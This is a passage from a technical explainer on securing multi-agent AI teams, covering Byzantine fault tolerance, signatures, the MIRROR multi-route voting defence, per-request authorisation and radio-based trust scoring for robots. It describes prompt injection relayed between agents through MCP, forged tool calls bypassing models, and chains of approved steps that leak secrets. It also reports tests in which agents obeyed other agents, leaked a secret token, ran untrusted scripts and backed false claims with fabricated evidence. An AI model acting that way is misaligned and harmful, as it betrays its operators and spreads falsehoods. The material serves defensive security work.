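A single link that stays bad can corrupt only one of the three copies, and C1 can go with the other two. But all three pass through Hub, and if Hub is bad, it can change every copy. Seven agents would be enough to tolerate two bad ones if every agent were linked to every other, but this team can't be sure of tolerating even one. It could tolerate a bad R2 if it knew Hub was sound, since everyone could adopt Hub's answer, but a guarantee against any one bad agent has to cover Hub too.

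If the bad link can change from round to round, sending each copy once isn't enough. An attacker could spoil the first path's copy on the link from R1 to Hub in round one, and the second path's copy on the link from C2 to C1 in round four. Santoro and Widmayer instead move the message one neighbour at a time and repeat it. R1 sends it to Hub directly, through R2 and through R3, for three rounds. The direct link delivers three copies, and the longer paths deliver two each because their first copies take two rounds to arrive. One fault per round can spoil at most three of these seven copies, so Hub gets at least four good ones and accepts the majority version. Hub then sends the message to C1 in the same way, for six rounds in total.

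The team could also add two more two-way links between the groups, R1–C1 and R2–C2, which would raise the node-connectivity to 3 and let the team survive any one bad agent. If agents sign their messages, one extra link is enough. In *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*, Vaidya and Tseng (2026) show that two-way networks with signatures need more than 2*f* agents and a node-connectivity above *f*. Signatures lower the requirement because a bad relay can no longer change a message without detection, so a single path of sound relays is enough. Without the extra link, signatures wouldn't be enough, because Hub could still refuse to pass anything on.

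### Why Coder can't tell who is at fault

All of this helps sound agents agree, but it doesn't necessarily tell them who is to blame. Coder received a report that a date-handling package was safe, and the package turned out to contain malicious code. The argument that Coder can't attribute the false report has four premises:

1. Coder's verdict depends only on what Coder has received and what it already knew.
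2. In one possible case, an attacker controls Researcher. Researcher writes "the package is safe", and the link delivers this unchanged.
3. In another, Researcher is sound and writes "the package is malicious", but an attacker on the link changes this to "the package is safe".
4. Everything else that reaches Coder is the same in both cases.

Coder then sees the same thing in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because Coder would blame Researcher with the same probability in both cases. Lamport and colleagues likewise say that when messages are unsigned, the failure of a line is "indistinguishable" from the failure of a processor at one end.

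The first premise is true by definition for any rule that uses Coder's view alone. The fourth is easier to dispute. Accidental faults often leave traces, such as a cut-off message or a failed checksum, and a hundred false but well-written reports are unlikely to be accidents. But an attacker who controls the link can write a hundred convincing reports as easily as one who controls Researcher. If Coder knows that compromised agents have caused nine out of ten past incidents, it can reasonably put the odds at nine to one that Researcher is compromised rather than the link. The false report doesn't change those odds, because it is equally likely in either case.

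Coder can still protect itself without knowing whether the fault is in Researcher or in the link. In either case, it should rely less on what arrives from Researcher, and a link-level score can fall without anyone identifying the source of the fault. Identifying the source matters for an agent-level score, because Reviewer uses that score too.

### What more evidence can settle

Suppose there is at most one fault in the team, and Researcher was supposed to send the same report to Coder and Reviewer. Reviewer can then send its copy to Coder through Planner. If Reviewer's copy also has "safe", the falsehood was in the report when it left Researcher, so the link isn't at fault, although Researcher may have picked up the falsehood from a doctored web page. If Reviewer's copy has "malicious", Coder still can't tell whether Researcher sent two versions, which is equivocation, or the link to Coder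 changed the report.

Researcher could also send the report to Coder again by another route. With three routes that share no link, Coder could recover what an uncompromised Researcher wrote even if one link were bad. But Coder receives messages only from Planner and Researcher, so it has at most two such routes. It can notice that two copies differ, but it can't tell which is right. Even with three routes, a compromised Researcher could send a different text over each. For this reason, *MIRROR*, which compares copies sent over several routes, offers no protection against a compromised agent. Coder might still receive a warning about the package over a majority of routes, but that wouldn't show who was to blame.

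A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, but that anyone can check. If the false report carries Researcher's valid signature, it wasn't forged in transit, so the fault lies with Researcher, its sources or someone who has its key. If Reviewer holds another report signed by Researcher, with the opposite conclusion about the same package, the two reports together prove equivocation. Lamport and colleagues use this method to expose a traitorous commander, whose signature appears on two different orders. They also recommend numbering messages, because otherwise an attacker could resend an old one with its signature intact.

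Coder can conclude much less from an invalid signature. Someone may have changed the text in transit, or a compromised Researcher may have attached a bad signature on purpose to make the link look compromised. Coder can reject the message in either case, so a forgery has the same effect as a missing message. Lamport and colleagues therefore treat a faulty line that can't forge signatures as no worse than a missing line.

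### Can a bad link count as a bad sender?

Treating every bad link as a bad sender avoids the difficulty of attribution. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including misbehave on only one link, so a bad sender could have produced whatever a bad link delivers. A method that lets the sound agents agree despite *f* bad agents therefore also works with *f* bad links. Lamport and colleagues accept this for unsigned messages, and count several bad lines at one processor as a single fault. However, the guarantee covers only the agents that still count as sound, so Researcher would lose its protection because of a fault on one of its links.

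This approach also uses up the limited number of faults a team can survive. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar, in *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus under Link Failures*, give an example with four processes that all send to one another. In one round, each process misses one message, each from a different sender. Only four of the twelve links have failed, but all four processes count as faulty senders. Blaming the receiver instead, where that helps, would still leave only two of the four processes counted as sound.

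Schmid and colleagues instead set one limit on how many of a process's incoming links can fail in a round and another on its outgoing links. If messages can get lost but not changed, agreement is possible when the number of processes is greater than the two limits combined. Four processes with a limit of one each way meet this condition, although the other approach would count all four as faulty. *All-to-All Communication with Mobile Edge Adversary* (2025) similarly limits the share of each node's links that an attacker can control in a round.

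The difference grows with the size of the network. Suppose 40 agents all talk to one another, and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. By a formula from Schmid and colleagues, the chance that at least one group of 20 gets through two rounds without losing a message among themselves is less than 1 in 10²³. If every lost message were blamed on a bad agent, then almost certainly fewer than half of the agents would count as sound. Yet each agent would miss only about four of its 39 incoming messages per round, and the per-agent limits could be as high as 19.

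Blaming agents for lost messages can permanently mark sound agents as faulty. Santoro and Widmayer point out that models which blame processors usually treat a processor as faulty forever after one lost message, so if every processor occasionally loses one, they will all eventually be classified as faulty. Schmid and Weiss, in *Consensus with Oral/Written Messages*, object that such errors can't reasonably be attributed to an "innocent sender node", and that blaming the receiver is usually wrong too.

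Attributing the fault wrongly can also leave it in place. If the link from Researcher to Coder is compromised and the team responds as DynaTrust does, it will remove Researcher and connect a replica to the same neighbours. If the replica's messages to Coder go through the same compromised gateway, the attacker can alter them too, and the team will soon have reason to remove the replica as well.

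## What a secure link shows about the agent behind it

To avoid removing sound agents this way, the team could secure the link so that nobody at the gateway could change Researcher's reports without Coder noticing. Coder could then rule out tampering and count a false report against Researcher or its sources. But Coder couldn't tell from a secure link whether to believe the next report.

People often conflate three claims when they call a connection "trusted". Integrity means that the text Coder received is the text the sender sent. Source authentication means that the sender was Researcher. Trustworthiness means that Researcher is sound and competent enough for Coder to rely on. A message can have integrity without coming from the agent it names, because an impostor's message can arrive unaltered. A compromised Researcher can also send false reports under its own name, which will pass any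 test of integrity and authentication.

Today's networks rely heavily on identity checks. Gil and colleagues argue that these checks are no longer enough for networks of robots and vehicles that act without a person in the loop. How such a machine behaves depends on its inputs and its control software, and an identity check examines neither.

### How far encryption and signatures reach

Most traffic between agents uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects ordinary websites. If anyone changes the data on the way, the receiving machine detects the change and rejects the data. The server presents a certificate that ties its name to its key, so the caller knows which server it has reached. The server usually identifies the caller by another credential, such as an access token.

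If Researcher connects directly to Coder, TLS and a valid credential show that the text came from Researcher and wasn't changed on the way. If the encryption ends at a gateway between them, Coder's session shows only that the text hasn't changed since it left the gateway. Coder has to rely on the gateway to report accurately what Researcher wrote, and even whether Researcher wrote anything.

An end-to-end signature from Researcher closes that gap, however many gateways the report passes through, as long as Coder has the right public key and only Researcher can use the secret one. The second condition is hard to meet. *MIRROR* points out that someone has to issue, store and replace the keys, and that language-model agents are prone to leaking what is in their context. A team can keep the key in separate software that the model can't read, but that software will still sign whatever the model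 writes, including text that an injected instruction told the model to write.

A credential can also be valid when the agent's model had no part in the request. In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi described flaws of this kind in agent software from Amazon, Google and the web company Vercel (The Hacker News, *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools*, 2026). Normally the model chooses a tool and the surrounding software runs it. The flawed software accepted any data that looked like a model's tool choice, in several cases without running the model. An attacker had to be authenticated to exploit Amazon's flaw, so they could pass the identity check legitimately and still bypass the model and the safety instructions in its prompt. The three companies have fixed the affected products.

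### Signed descriptions of agents

In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent introduces itself with an agent card, a structured file that lists its name, provider, network address, skills and the kinds of login it accepts. Version 1.0 of the specification lets providers sign their cards but doesn't require it. To sign a card, the provider puts it into a standard form, so that harmless differences such as the order of the fields don't invalidate the signature, and then signs it with a secret key. Other agents can get the matching public key and check the signature before they rely on the card.

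A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. This prevents an attacker from replacing Researcher's address with an impostor's. If Coder then connects to the listed address over TLS, it has good evidence that it has reached the server Researcher's provider intended.

The signature doesn't cover the messages that Researcher sends afterwards. Agent2Agent leaves the caller's identity to the connection rather than the message, so if a gateway sits between the two agents, Coder again depends on the gateway. The signature doesn't make the card true either. A provider can sign a card that promises expert security research even if the agent is bad at it. If an attacker alters Researcher's memory in February, a card from January will still pass the check in March because the card hasn't changed.

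### One message over several routes

MIRROR, a method from October 2026, protects messages against a dishonest gateway without using keys. It sends each message over *k* routes, where a route is a separate way of getting from sender to receiver, such as a different gateway, message service or region. The number *k* is odd. With five routes, it works as follows:

1. Researcher's model writes its report once. The software turns the report into a fixed string of bytes, which includes a sequence number and the time.
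2. The software computes a digest of those bytes. This is a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
3. Three of the routes carry the full report and the digest. The other two carry only the digest, which saves bandwidth.
4. Coder's software counts the digests and looks for one that at least three of the five routes agree on. A route that delivers nothing in time counts as a missing vote. The total stays at five, so an attacker can't lower the bar by blocking routes.
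5. If a digest wins, the software takes the report from any route whose full copy matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

The digest contains no secret, so an attacker who rewrites the report can compute a new digest to match, and a receiver with only one route wouldn't notice the change. Voting across the five routes protects against this, because an attacker who controls two of them can give its version at most two votes, while the original gets three. Three of the routes carry a full copy of the report, so at least one full copy travels over a route the attacker doesn't control.

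Coder is therefore guaranteed to receive the original report and not accept an altered one if an attacker controls fewer than half of the routes. This assumes that the attacker can't write a different report with the same digest. Ordinary breakdowns reduce the number of compromised routes the system can tolerate. If two routes are compromised and a third is down, each version has two votes and Coder rejects the message.

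Several routes may depend on the same company, though the analysis so far treats them as separate. An attacker who takes over that company's systems gets all its routes at once. MIRROR's rule is that no single provider, region or administrator should carry a majority. Splitting five routes 2, 2, 1 among three providers protects against the compromise of any one provider, since the attacker gets at most two votes. Compromising any two would give the attacker at least three, so a team that wanted to survive that would need five providers with one route each.

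The researchers tested the five-route version on 427 short programming tasks. Their attacker rewrote messages in transit to add an unwanted function to the code, and sent the same altered text over every route it controlled, which is the best strategy against a vote. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes, and always succeeded when it controlled three or more. The paper acknowledges that this jump from 0% to 100% follows from the counting argument, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

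The researchers compared MIRROR with another defence, in which a language model judges each message. Across four team layouts, the judge cut the attack success rate almost to zero but wrongly blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. In a separate test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended team, while MIRROR used no extra tokens. MIRROR does add network traffic and some delay, which the researchers didn't measure.

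The main weakness in the evidence is that all five test routes led to the same backend. Under MIRROR's own rule they formed a single group, and anyone who took over the backend would have controlled every vote. The tests can't show whether a company could find five routes that fail independently. Two gateways with different names may rent the same servers, and the company may not find out until both fail together. The software also drops routes that disagree with the majority, so an attacker might slow down honest routes until it drops them.

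MIRROR also assumes that the agents at both ends are honest, so a false report from a compromised Researcher would win the vote unanimously. For teams that can already manage keys, the paper recommends signatures instead, because they expose tampering even on a single route.

| Method | Is the text unaltered? | Did the named agent send it? | Is that agent sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS on a direct connection | Yes | Yes, if both ends identify themselves | Not shown |
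| TLS through a gateway | Only since the gateway | Only on the gateway's word | Not shown |
| End-to-end signature | Yes | Yes, if only that agent can use the key | Not shown |
| Signed agent card | Yes, for the card only | Shows who issued the card | Not shown |
| MIRROR | Yes, if fewer than half of the routes are bad | Only on the routes' word | Not shown |

### A sound link from a misled agent

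Every row has the same entry in the last column because these methods protect a message only after an agent has written it. Suppose Researcher reads a doctored web page and passes an instruction from it to Coder as part of an ordinary task. The message would pass every check in the table because Researcher really did send it and nobody altered it.

In October 2026, several outlets reported that the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks of this kind. The attacks exploited weaknesses in how agents communicate, including over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to tools, data and other agents. MCP is widely used, and its development kits are downloaded more than 500 million times a month, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*.

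The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The attack begins when one agent takes in a malicious instruction from material it is working on. It then passes the instruction to the next agent as normal work. The second agent trusts the first because both are internal, so it carries out a request it might have refused from an outsider. In some cases this could give the attacker access to internal services that nobody outside the network can reach directly.

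Infobae adds that these attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended. The first agent passes on a task, the second accepts it as legitimate, and the third performs a permitted action. Someone inspecting any single link would see normal traffic.

Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting", since the instruction enters through one communication system and then exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier, of the security firm X41 D-Sec, thinks it is essentially a form of prompt injection. Stronger encryption wouldn't have helped, because the second agent received exactly what the first one sent.

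The flaws varied widely in severity. Rapid7's scored 2.7 out of 10, and one in a Google tool that connects agents to databases scored 8. The Google tool could follow a redirection to an internal address without properly checking the destination. Both companies have fixed their flaws. Le Fil IA's *MCP pour la communication entre agents* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report, says that Google and four other organisations acknowledged vulnerabilities within five months. This is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one company. But the scores rate faults in particular tools, not how readily agents obey one another, and a researcher's demonstrations can't show how often real attackers use the method.

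Experiments on the models themselves give a better idea of how readily they obey. Lupinacci and colleagues found in 2025 that some language models that refused a harmful command from a user carried out the same command when another agent asked. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes tests by the company AE Studio in which more recent models still sometimes gave in to other agents. The testers asked coding agents to repair a pricing service and gave each one a secret token, with instructions not to share it. The agents could get help from a forum of 24 other agents, which demanded the token and asked them to run an untrusted script.

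Over 181 trials with nine models, the coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The models differed widely, and most of the leaked tokens came from two openly available ones, DeepSeek and GLM 5.3. The other agents got the coding agents to do these things by asking, without forging a name or altering a message.

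A confirmed identity can even help a falsehood spread. Microsoft tested a network of more than 100 live agents, each acting for a person, and found that an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim. Other agents then backed the claim with convincing but fabricated evidence. A reader could use signatures to see which agents made each statement, but a long list of genuine signatures might make the claim look more credible than it was.

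### Permission for each request

A team can limit this kind of damage without knowing whether Researcher is sound. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines what the caller may do. Per-request authorisation checks this for each request, based on the caller, the receiver, the action and the context. Ordinary program code applies the rules outside any language model, so a persuasive message can't create an exception.

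The example team might use rules like these:

| Caller | Receiver | Action | Context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Coder | recommend a package | any | allow |
| Researcher | Coder | run a command | any | refuse |
| Coder | Deployer | release a program | Reviewer has approved this exact version | allow |
| Coder | Deployer | release a program | no approval on record | refuse |

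These are link-level rules, because whether a request is allowed depends on both the agent sending it and the agent receiving it. The same command could be acceptable from Planner to Coder and forbidden from Researcher to Coder. Unlike w(*i*,*j*), the rules don't estimate anything. Researcher can't run commands through Coder even if its trust score is 0.99, so an adversary who builds up a good record over months gains no new powers. Google's repair to its database tool follows similar reasoning. The tool now refuses to contact unsafe addresses, whichever agent asks.

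An authorisation decision depends on reliable information. The caller's name has to be genuine, so authorisation still needs source authentication. The context has to come from somewhere the caller can't write to. If Deployer relied on Coder's statement that Reviewer had approved a program, a compromised Coder could falsely claim approval. Deployer should instead check for Reviewer's signature on a digest of the program. If Coder changes the program after approval, its digest will no longer match the signed one, and Deployer will refuse the request.

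Requests that pass through several agents are harder to check. Suppose a user has permission to change the test servers but not the live ones, and Deployer can change both. The user's request reaches Deployer through Planner and Coder. If Deployer checks only that Coder may ask for a change, the user can get a live server changed without permission. Security engineers call Deployer a confused deputy in this case, because it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

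One remedy is for the request to carry a verifiable record of everyone it has come through, and for Deployer to do only what all of them are permitted to do. Deployer could then change the test servers but not the live ones. David Soria Parra, a co-creator of MCP, said in a September 2026 talk that systems need to make clear which user an agent is working for. ITmedia reports that he named authentication and authorisation among MCP's priorities for the next twelve months. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of live agents, reports that the US standards agency NIST also made agent identity and authorisation priorities in an initiative it announced in February 2026.

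Such a record wouldn't reveal that the instruction came from the doctored web page. It would list the user, Planner, Researcher and Coder, all of them genuine, but not the page's author, who never made a request. The instruction would therefore be treated as having the user's full authority. The rules could still block an action the user isn't allowed to take, but they would permit any other, such as deleting the user's own files.

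### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A series of requests can also be harmful even when each one is acceptable. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, found this when testing coding agents from several companies. In the pattern he exploited, an agent reads a stranger's bug report, gets approval for a few commands that look safe, and then posts the output publicly by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said, but together they can make a secret public.

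Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported, but he kept finding others. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without the agent connecting to an attacker's machine. Google's agent didn't enforce a restriction that its operator had set, and the resulting security notice carried the maximum severity of 10. A correct program would have enforced the restriction. The leak through a series of approved steps is harder to prevent, because a program that checks each request separately can apply every rule correctly and still allow it.

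The rules could treat earlier steps as part of the context. For example, once Coder has read a secret key, the system could refuse any request from Coder to post in public. That would break the chain Meged used. It would also stop Coder from publishing ordinary test results after using the key to run the tests, so somebody would have to approve those posts or give the testing job to another agent. An agent's permissions also limit the possible harm, because an attacker gains little from controlling an agent that has no access to sensitive tools, as The Hacker News notes of the Amazon, Google and Vercel flaws.

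No permission rule can detect a false statement in a permitted message. Researcher's job includes recommending packages, so when it recommends a malicious one, the caller, receiver, action and context are all permitted. A rule strict enough to block that recommendation would also block the good ones. Coder has to examine the package or judge by how Researcher's earlier recommendations turned out.

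## Judging a neighbour from repeated observations of a link

Judging Researcher by its earlier recommendations means waiting until somebody finds out whether each one was good. Robots that communicate by radio can get evidence sooner, because some features of a radio signal depend on the sender's location, and the receiver can measure them for every message, whatever it contains.

In research on robot teams, each measurement gives a trust observation α(*i*,*j*), a number between 0 and 1 for one transmission from robot *j* to robot *i*. Radio noise makes a single observation unreliable. But if the observations average more than one half for legitimate senders and less than one half for malicious ones, a receiver that collects enough of them can tell the two apart. In this literature, "malicious" also covers robots that malfunction.

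### A fingerprint from radio waves

The best-developed observations of this kind come from work on the Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many false identities. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of flying robots that position themselves near the ground robots they serve. An attacker can draw the flying robots away from the real ground robots by inventing many false ones in one corner.

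However, the invented robots' messages all leave from the attacker's own antenna, so they reach a receiver from the same directions, usually several because radio waves also bounce off walls and furniture. The signal strengths from these directions form a fingerprint of the sender's position. An attacker can write anything in a message, but it can't predict exactly how the room will scatter the signal.

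Measuring these directions normally requires an antenna array too bulky for a small robot, so Gil and colleagues borrowed a technique from radar. The robot takes readings as it spins in place and combines them as if they came from many antennas. It carries two antennas and uses the ratio between their readings, so an attacker can't disguise itself by changing its transmission power.

The observation is the product of the likelihood that the signal comes from the location the sender reports and, for each other sender, the likelihood that its fingerprint differs from this sender's. Suppose the location likelihood is 0.9, and two other senders have likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.05 of sharing the fingerprint. The observation is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.77. If the 0.1 were 0.95 instead, the observation would fall to about 0.04.

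In indoor tests with two flying robots and ten ground robots, the method detected 96% of the false identities. The flying robots ended up an average of 3 cm from their ideal positions even when more than 75% of the apparent ground robots were fake. Reflections helped the receiver distinguish senders. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, it could distinguish two senders only if they were at least 3° apart, but in an ordinary room it could do so even when they were in line. Each attacker had only one antenna, so the tests don't cover an attacker that transmits from several places at once.

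Other equipment can supply similar observations. In *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019), each robot carries small tags that reflect incoming signals in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's location. In their 2023 survey, Gil and colleagues expect 6G mobile networks to provide positions as a default service, which would make checking locations much easier.

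### Adding up the observations

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out what a team can do with such observations, whatever equipment produces them. Their robots each start with a number, such as a proposed heading, and have to agree on one. The method works as follows:

1. For the first *T*₀ rounds, the robots collect observations but don't change their numbers.
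2. After each transmission, the receiver subtracts one half from the observation and adds the result to a running total for that link, β(*i*,*j*) = Σ(α(*i*,*j*) − ½).
3. The receiver trusts the neighbour as long as the total is zero or more.
4. Once the waiting period is over, each robot repeatedly averages its own number with those of the neighbours it trusts. Neighbours it doesn't trust get a weight of zero.

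The totals keep changing after the waiting period, so a robot can correct an earlier mistake. Here are five made-up observations for each of two neighbours:

| Transmission | Observation of A | Total for A | Observation of B | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

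The receiver trusts A throughout, despite two poor observations. It trusts B after the first transmission but not after the second. An observation of exactly 0.5 carries no information and leaves the total unchanged.

A robot gives all its trusted neighbours the same weight, which a setting called κ limits to at most 1/κ. With κ = 10, a robot that trusts four neighbours gives each a weight of 0.1 and keeps 0.6 for its own number. It must give untrusted neighbours a weight of exactly zero. Nothing keeps pulling these robots back towards their starting numbers, so even with a low weight, an attacker that never changes its number would eventually draw them to it.

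### How many observations are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random numbers, limits how often the running total can mislead. If a legitimate neighbour's observations average ½ + *d*, the chance that its total is below zero after *n* observations is at most

exp(−2*nd*²).

If the observations average 0.6, *d* is 0.1, and the chance of misjudging the neighbour is at most 0.14 after 100 observations and 0.0003 after 400. The same limits apply to the chance of trusting a malicious neighbour whose observations average 0.4.

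These figures are for one link at one moment. A team needs every legitimate robot to keep judging all its neighbours correctly. Yemini and colleagues add up the chances of error over all links and all later rounds. For 15 legitimate and 30 malicious robots, with average observations of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, their formula gives a less than 1% chance of any further mistake after about 750 rounds.

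The true chance of error can be far lower, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for observations that vary across the whole range from 0 to 1. Yemini and colleagues ran simulations with averages of 0.55 and 0.45. After 150 observations, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of error on a link is at most 47%. But even in their noisiest setting, the observations stayed within 0.3 of the average, which makes the actual chance roughly 1 in 5,000. They also derive tighter limits for observations whose variance is known.

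### Agreement despite a malicious majority

Yemini and colleagues prove that the legitimate robots will reach agreement with probability 1, however many malicious robots there are, under three conditions:

- The legitimate robots form a connected network among themselves, so that any two can reach each other without going through a malicious one.
- Observations average above one half for legitimate senders and below one half for malicious ones.
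- The observations are independent of one another.

Each robot then makes only a limited number of mistakes before it classifies all its neighbours correctly for good, but the robots cannot tell when the last mistake has happened.

The theorem holds even with no waiting period, but it guarantees only that the robots agree, and they may agree on the wrong number. Any malicious value that enters the average early can permanently shift the final result. A second theorem limits this shift, and the limit shrinks exponentially as the waiting period *T*₀ grows. A longer wait therefore improves accuracy but delays the result.

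The classical 2*f* + 1 threshold is much stricter, since it requires the number of malicious agents to be less than half the network's connectivity. In the simulations, every malicious robot was linked to every legitimate one, so the classical methods could tolerate at most two malicious robots alongside 15 legitimate ones. With the trust observations and a wait of 150 rounds, 30 malicious robots had a negligible effect on the result.

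This doesn't contradict the classical proofs, because they assume that agents have only the messages to go on. The argument that Coder can't tell a lying sender from a tampered link likewise assumed that everything else reaching Coder was the same in both cases, but a radio measurement can differ between them.

The running total also works against attackers whose messages look reasonable, because it does not depend on the values they send. In one simulated attack, the malicious robots sent the largest permitted value, which a filter for extreme numbers could have caught. In another, they sent values close to the legitimate robots' average and pushed it gently in one direction. A filter could miss this second attack.

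Unlike the classical guarantee, however, this one is probabilistic, because noise affects any defence based on wireless signals, as *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out. The paper proposes a defence whose guarantees hold with certainty against attackers that copy an existing agent's identity. All the copies carry the original's digital signature, so the method treats them as a single type, however many there are. The defence still requires a suitably connected network.

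Independence is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still. A metal cabinet might then distort a legitimate robot's signal in the same way every round, and a hundred observations would reveal little more than one. Their simulations can't show how serious this problem is, because the observations came from a random number generator that made them independent by design.

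### Learning about agents without a link

A receiver can collect observations only from agents that send to it, but it may also need to know about others, for example before it sends them something. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022), each agent therefore keeps an opinion between 0 and 1 about every other agent and shares its opinions along its outgoing links.

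An agent's opinion of a neighbour it hears from directly is 1 if the running total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For any other agent, it averages its own previous opinion with those of the senders it currently trusts. An opinion of at least one half counts as trust, and all agents trust each other at the start.

Suppose five robots have the same links as the example team, plus one from Deployer to Planner, and Coder is malicious. Reviewer and Deployer hear from Coder directly, and both lower their opinion of it to 0. Planner hears from both. In the next round, it averages its own opinion of 1 with their two zeros and gets 0.33, so it stops trusting Coder. Researcher hears only from Planner, so its opinion stays at 1 in that round, then falls to 0.67 and 0.39 in the next two. Three rounds after Reviewer and Deployer lowered their opinions, Researcher can therefore avoid sending anything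 to Coder, although it has never received a signal from Coder.

Akgün and colleagues prove that all legitimate agents eventually classify every agent correctly, again with probability 1. Besides reliable observations, this requires that the legitimate agents can all reach one another along one-way links, and that at least one of them hears directly from each malicious agent. The example team needs the extra link because without it nobody would hear from Deployer, so nobody could find out whether it was malicious.

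Malicious agents can spread false opinions only until their direct neighbours stop trusting them. The damage then fades as new opinions replace the false ones. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), robots in a flock tracking a moving object also ask their neighbours to help them reject false identities.

### Attackers that behave most of the time

A fixed threshold of one half can miss an attacker that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose observations average 0.7 for normal transmissions and 0.3 for attacks. A robot that attacks 30% of the time then averages 0.58, so its running total keeps rising and its neighbours trust it indefinitely.

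In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbours. Each robot adds up the observations for each neighbour and trusts those whose totals are close enough to the highest. The permitted gap grows with the number of rounds *n*, roughly as √(*n* ln *n*). Chance differences between two legitimate neighbours typically grow as √*n*, so they eventually stay within the gap. If a robot attacks at a steady rate, its shortfall grows in proportion to *n* and eventually exceeds the gap.

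The table applies this rule to the averages of 0.7 and 0.3. The last column gives the first round in which the attacker's expected shortfall relative to a typical legitimate neighbour exceeds the permitted gap.

| Share of rounds with an attack | Average observation | Verdict with a fixed threshold of ½ | Rounds until the new rule catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | malicious | about 18 |
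| 50% | 0.50 | depends on chance | about 120 |
| 30% | 0.58 | trusted | about 420 |
| 10% | 0.66 | trusted | about 5,400 |

Actual detection tends to come a little sooner, because the best neighbour's total is usually higher than a typical neighbour's. In simulations with 20 legitimate and 30 malicious robots, constant attackers lasted about 20 rounds on average before detection, and those that attacked less often lasted longer. Attackers that lasted longer shifted the final result further, although the legitimate robots still agreed with one another.

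The new rule also works when the average scores for attacks and normal transmissions are on the same side of one half, though attacks must still score lower on average. The attacker can also choose when to attack based on its own past attacks, whereas earlier proofs generally assumed that it attacked in every round or at random with a fixed probability.

The proof still holds if attacks become rarer over time, provided that the chance of an attack in round *t* falls as 1/(*t* + 1)^*c* with *c* below one half. With *c* = 0.6, an attacker would strike just under 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Its expected shortfall would be about 39, far below the permitted gap of about 300, and the difference would grow over time. Such an attacker has little effect on a running average, but in other tasks a single well-timed attack may be enough to do harm.

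### The link as instrument

Every observation and running total belongs to one link, and Akgün and colleagues describe the total as a trust value for the link. Yet all these papers classify agents as legitimate or malicious, and assume that a link's observations depend on which kind of agent is sending. The receiver therefore uses observations of the link to judge the agent. Two receivers may disagree about a sender at first because of noise. Once both have stopped making mistakes, they give the same verdict, so the matrix of verdicts reduces to a vector with one entry per sender.

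The model leaves out the case of a sound sender on a compromised link. Suppose an attacker blocks Coder's signal to Reviewer and transmits altered messages from somewhere else. The altered signal comes from the wrong direction, so Reviewer's total for Coder falls and Reviewer stops listening to Coder. This protects Reviewer, but Reviewer also sends the others its opinion that Coder is malicious. If the attacker did the same on Coder's link to Deployer, the whole team would come to reject Coder, even though it is a sound robot.

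The opposite mistake, trusting a malicious robot, is harder to notice. If an attacker installs malicious software on a genuine robot, the robot still passes the angle-of-arrival test, because it transmits from the place it reports and no other robot shares its fingerprint. Each new message makes its neighbours more confident in it. If its observations average 0.6, the chance that a given neighbour distrusts it after 400 of them is at most 0.0003. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the second condition, that malicious senders average below one half, no longer holds. Gil and colleagues designed their test for forged identities, and it can't detect a change of software that doesn't affect the robot's signal or reported position.

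Yemini and colleagues mention cameras and models of how a system should behave as other sources of observations. A camera could show that a robot isn't moving as it reports, even if the robot's signal is genuine. The theorem would then apply to any misbehaviour that reliably lowers the camera's observations.

Language-model agents in data centres can't learn anything useful from the direction of a signal. Coder could instead score each of Researcher's messages with a detector like that of He and colleagues, and add up the scores in the same way. But an attacker could word its messages to score well, which it can't do with a measurement that ignores the content. A detector with a blind spot would also repeat the same error, so all 400 scores could be wrong.

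## Combining many ratings into one score per agent

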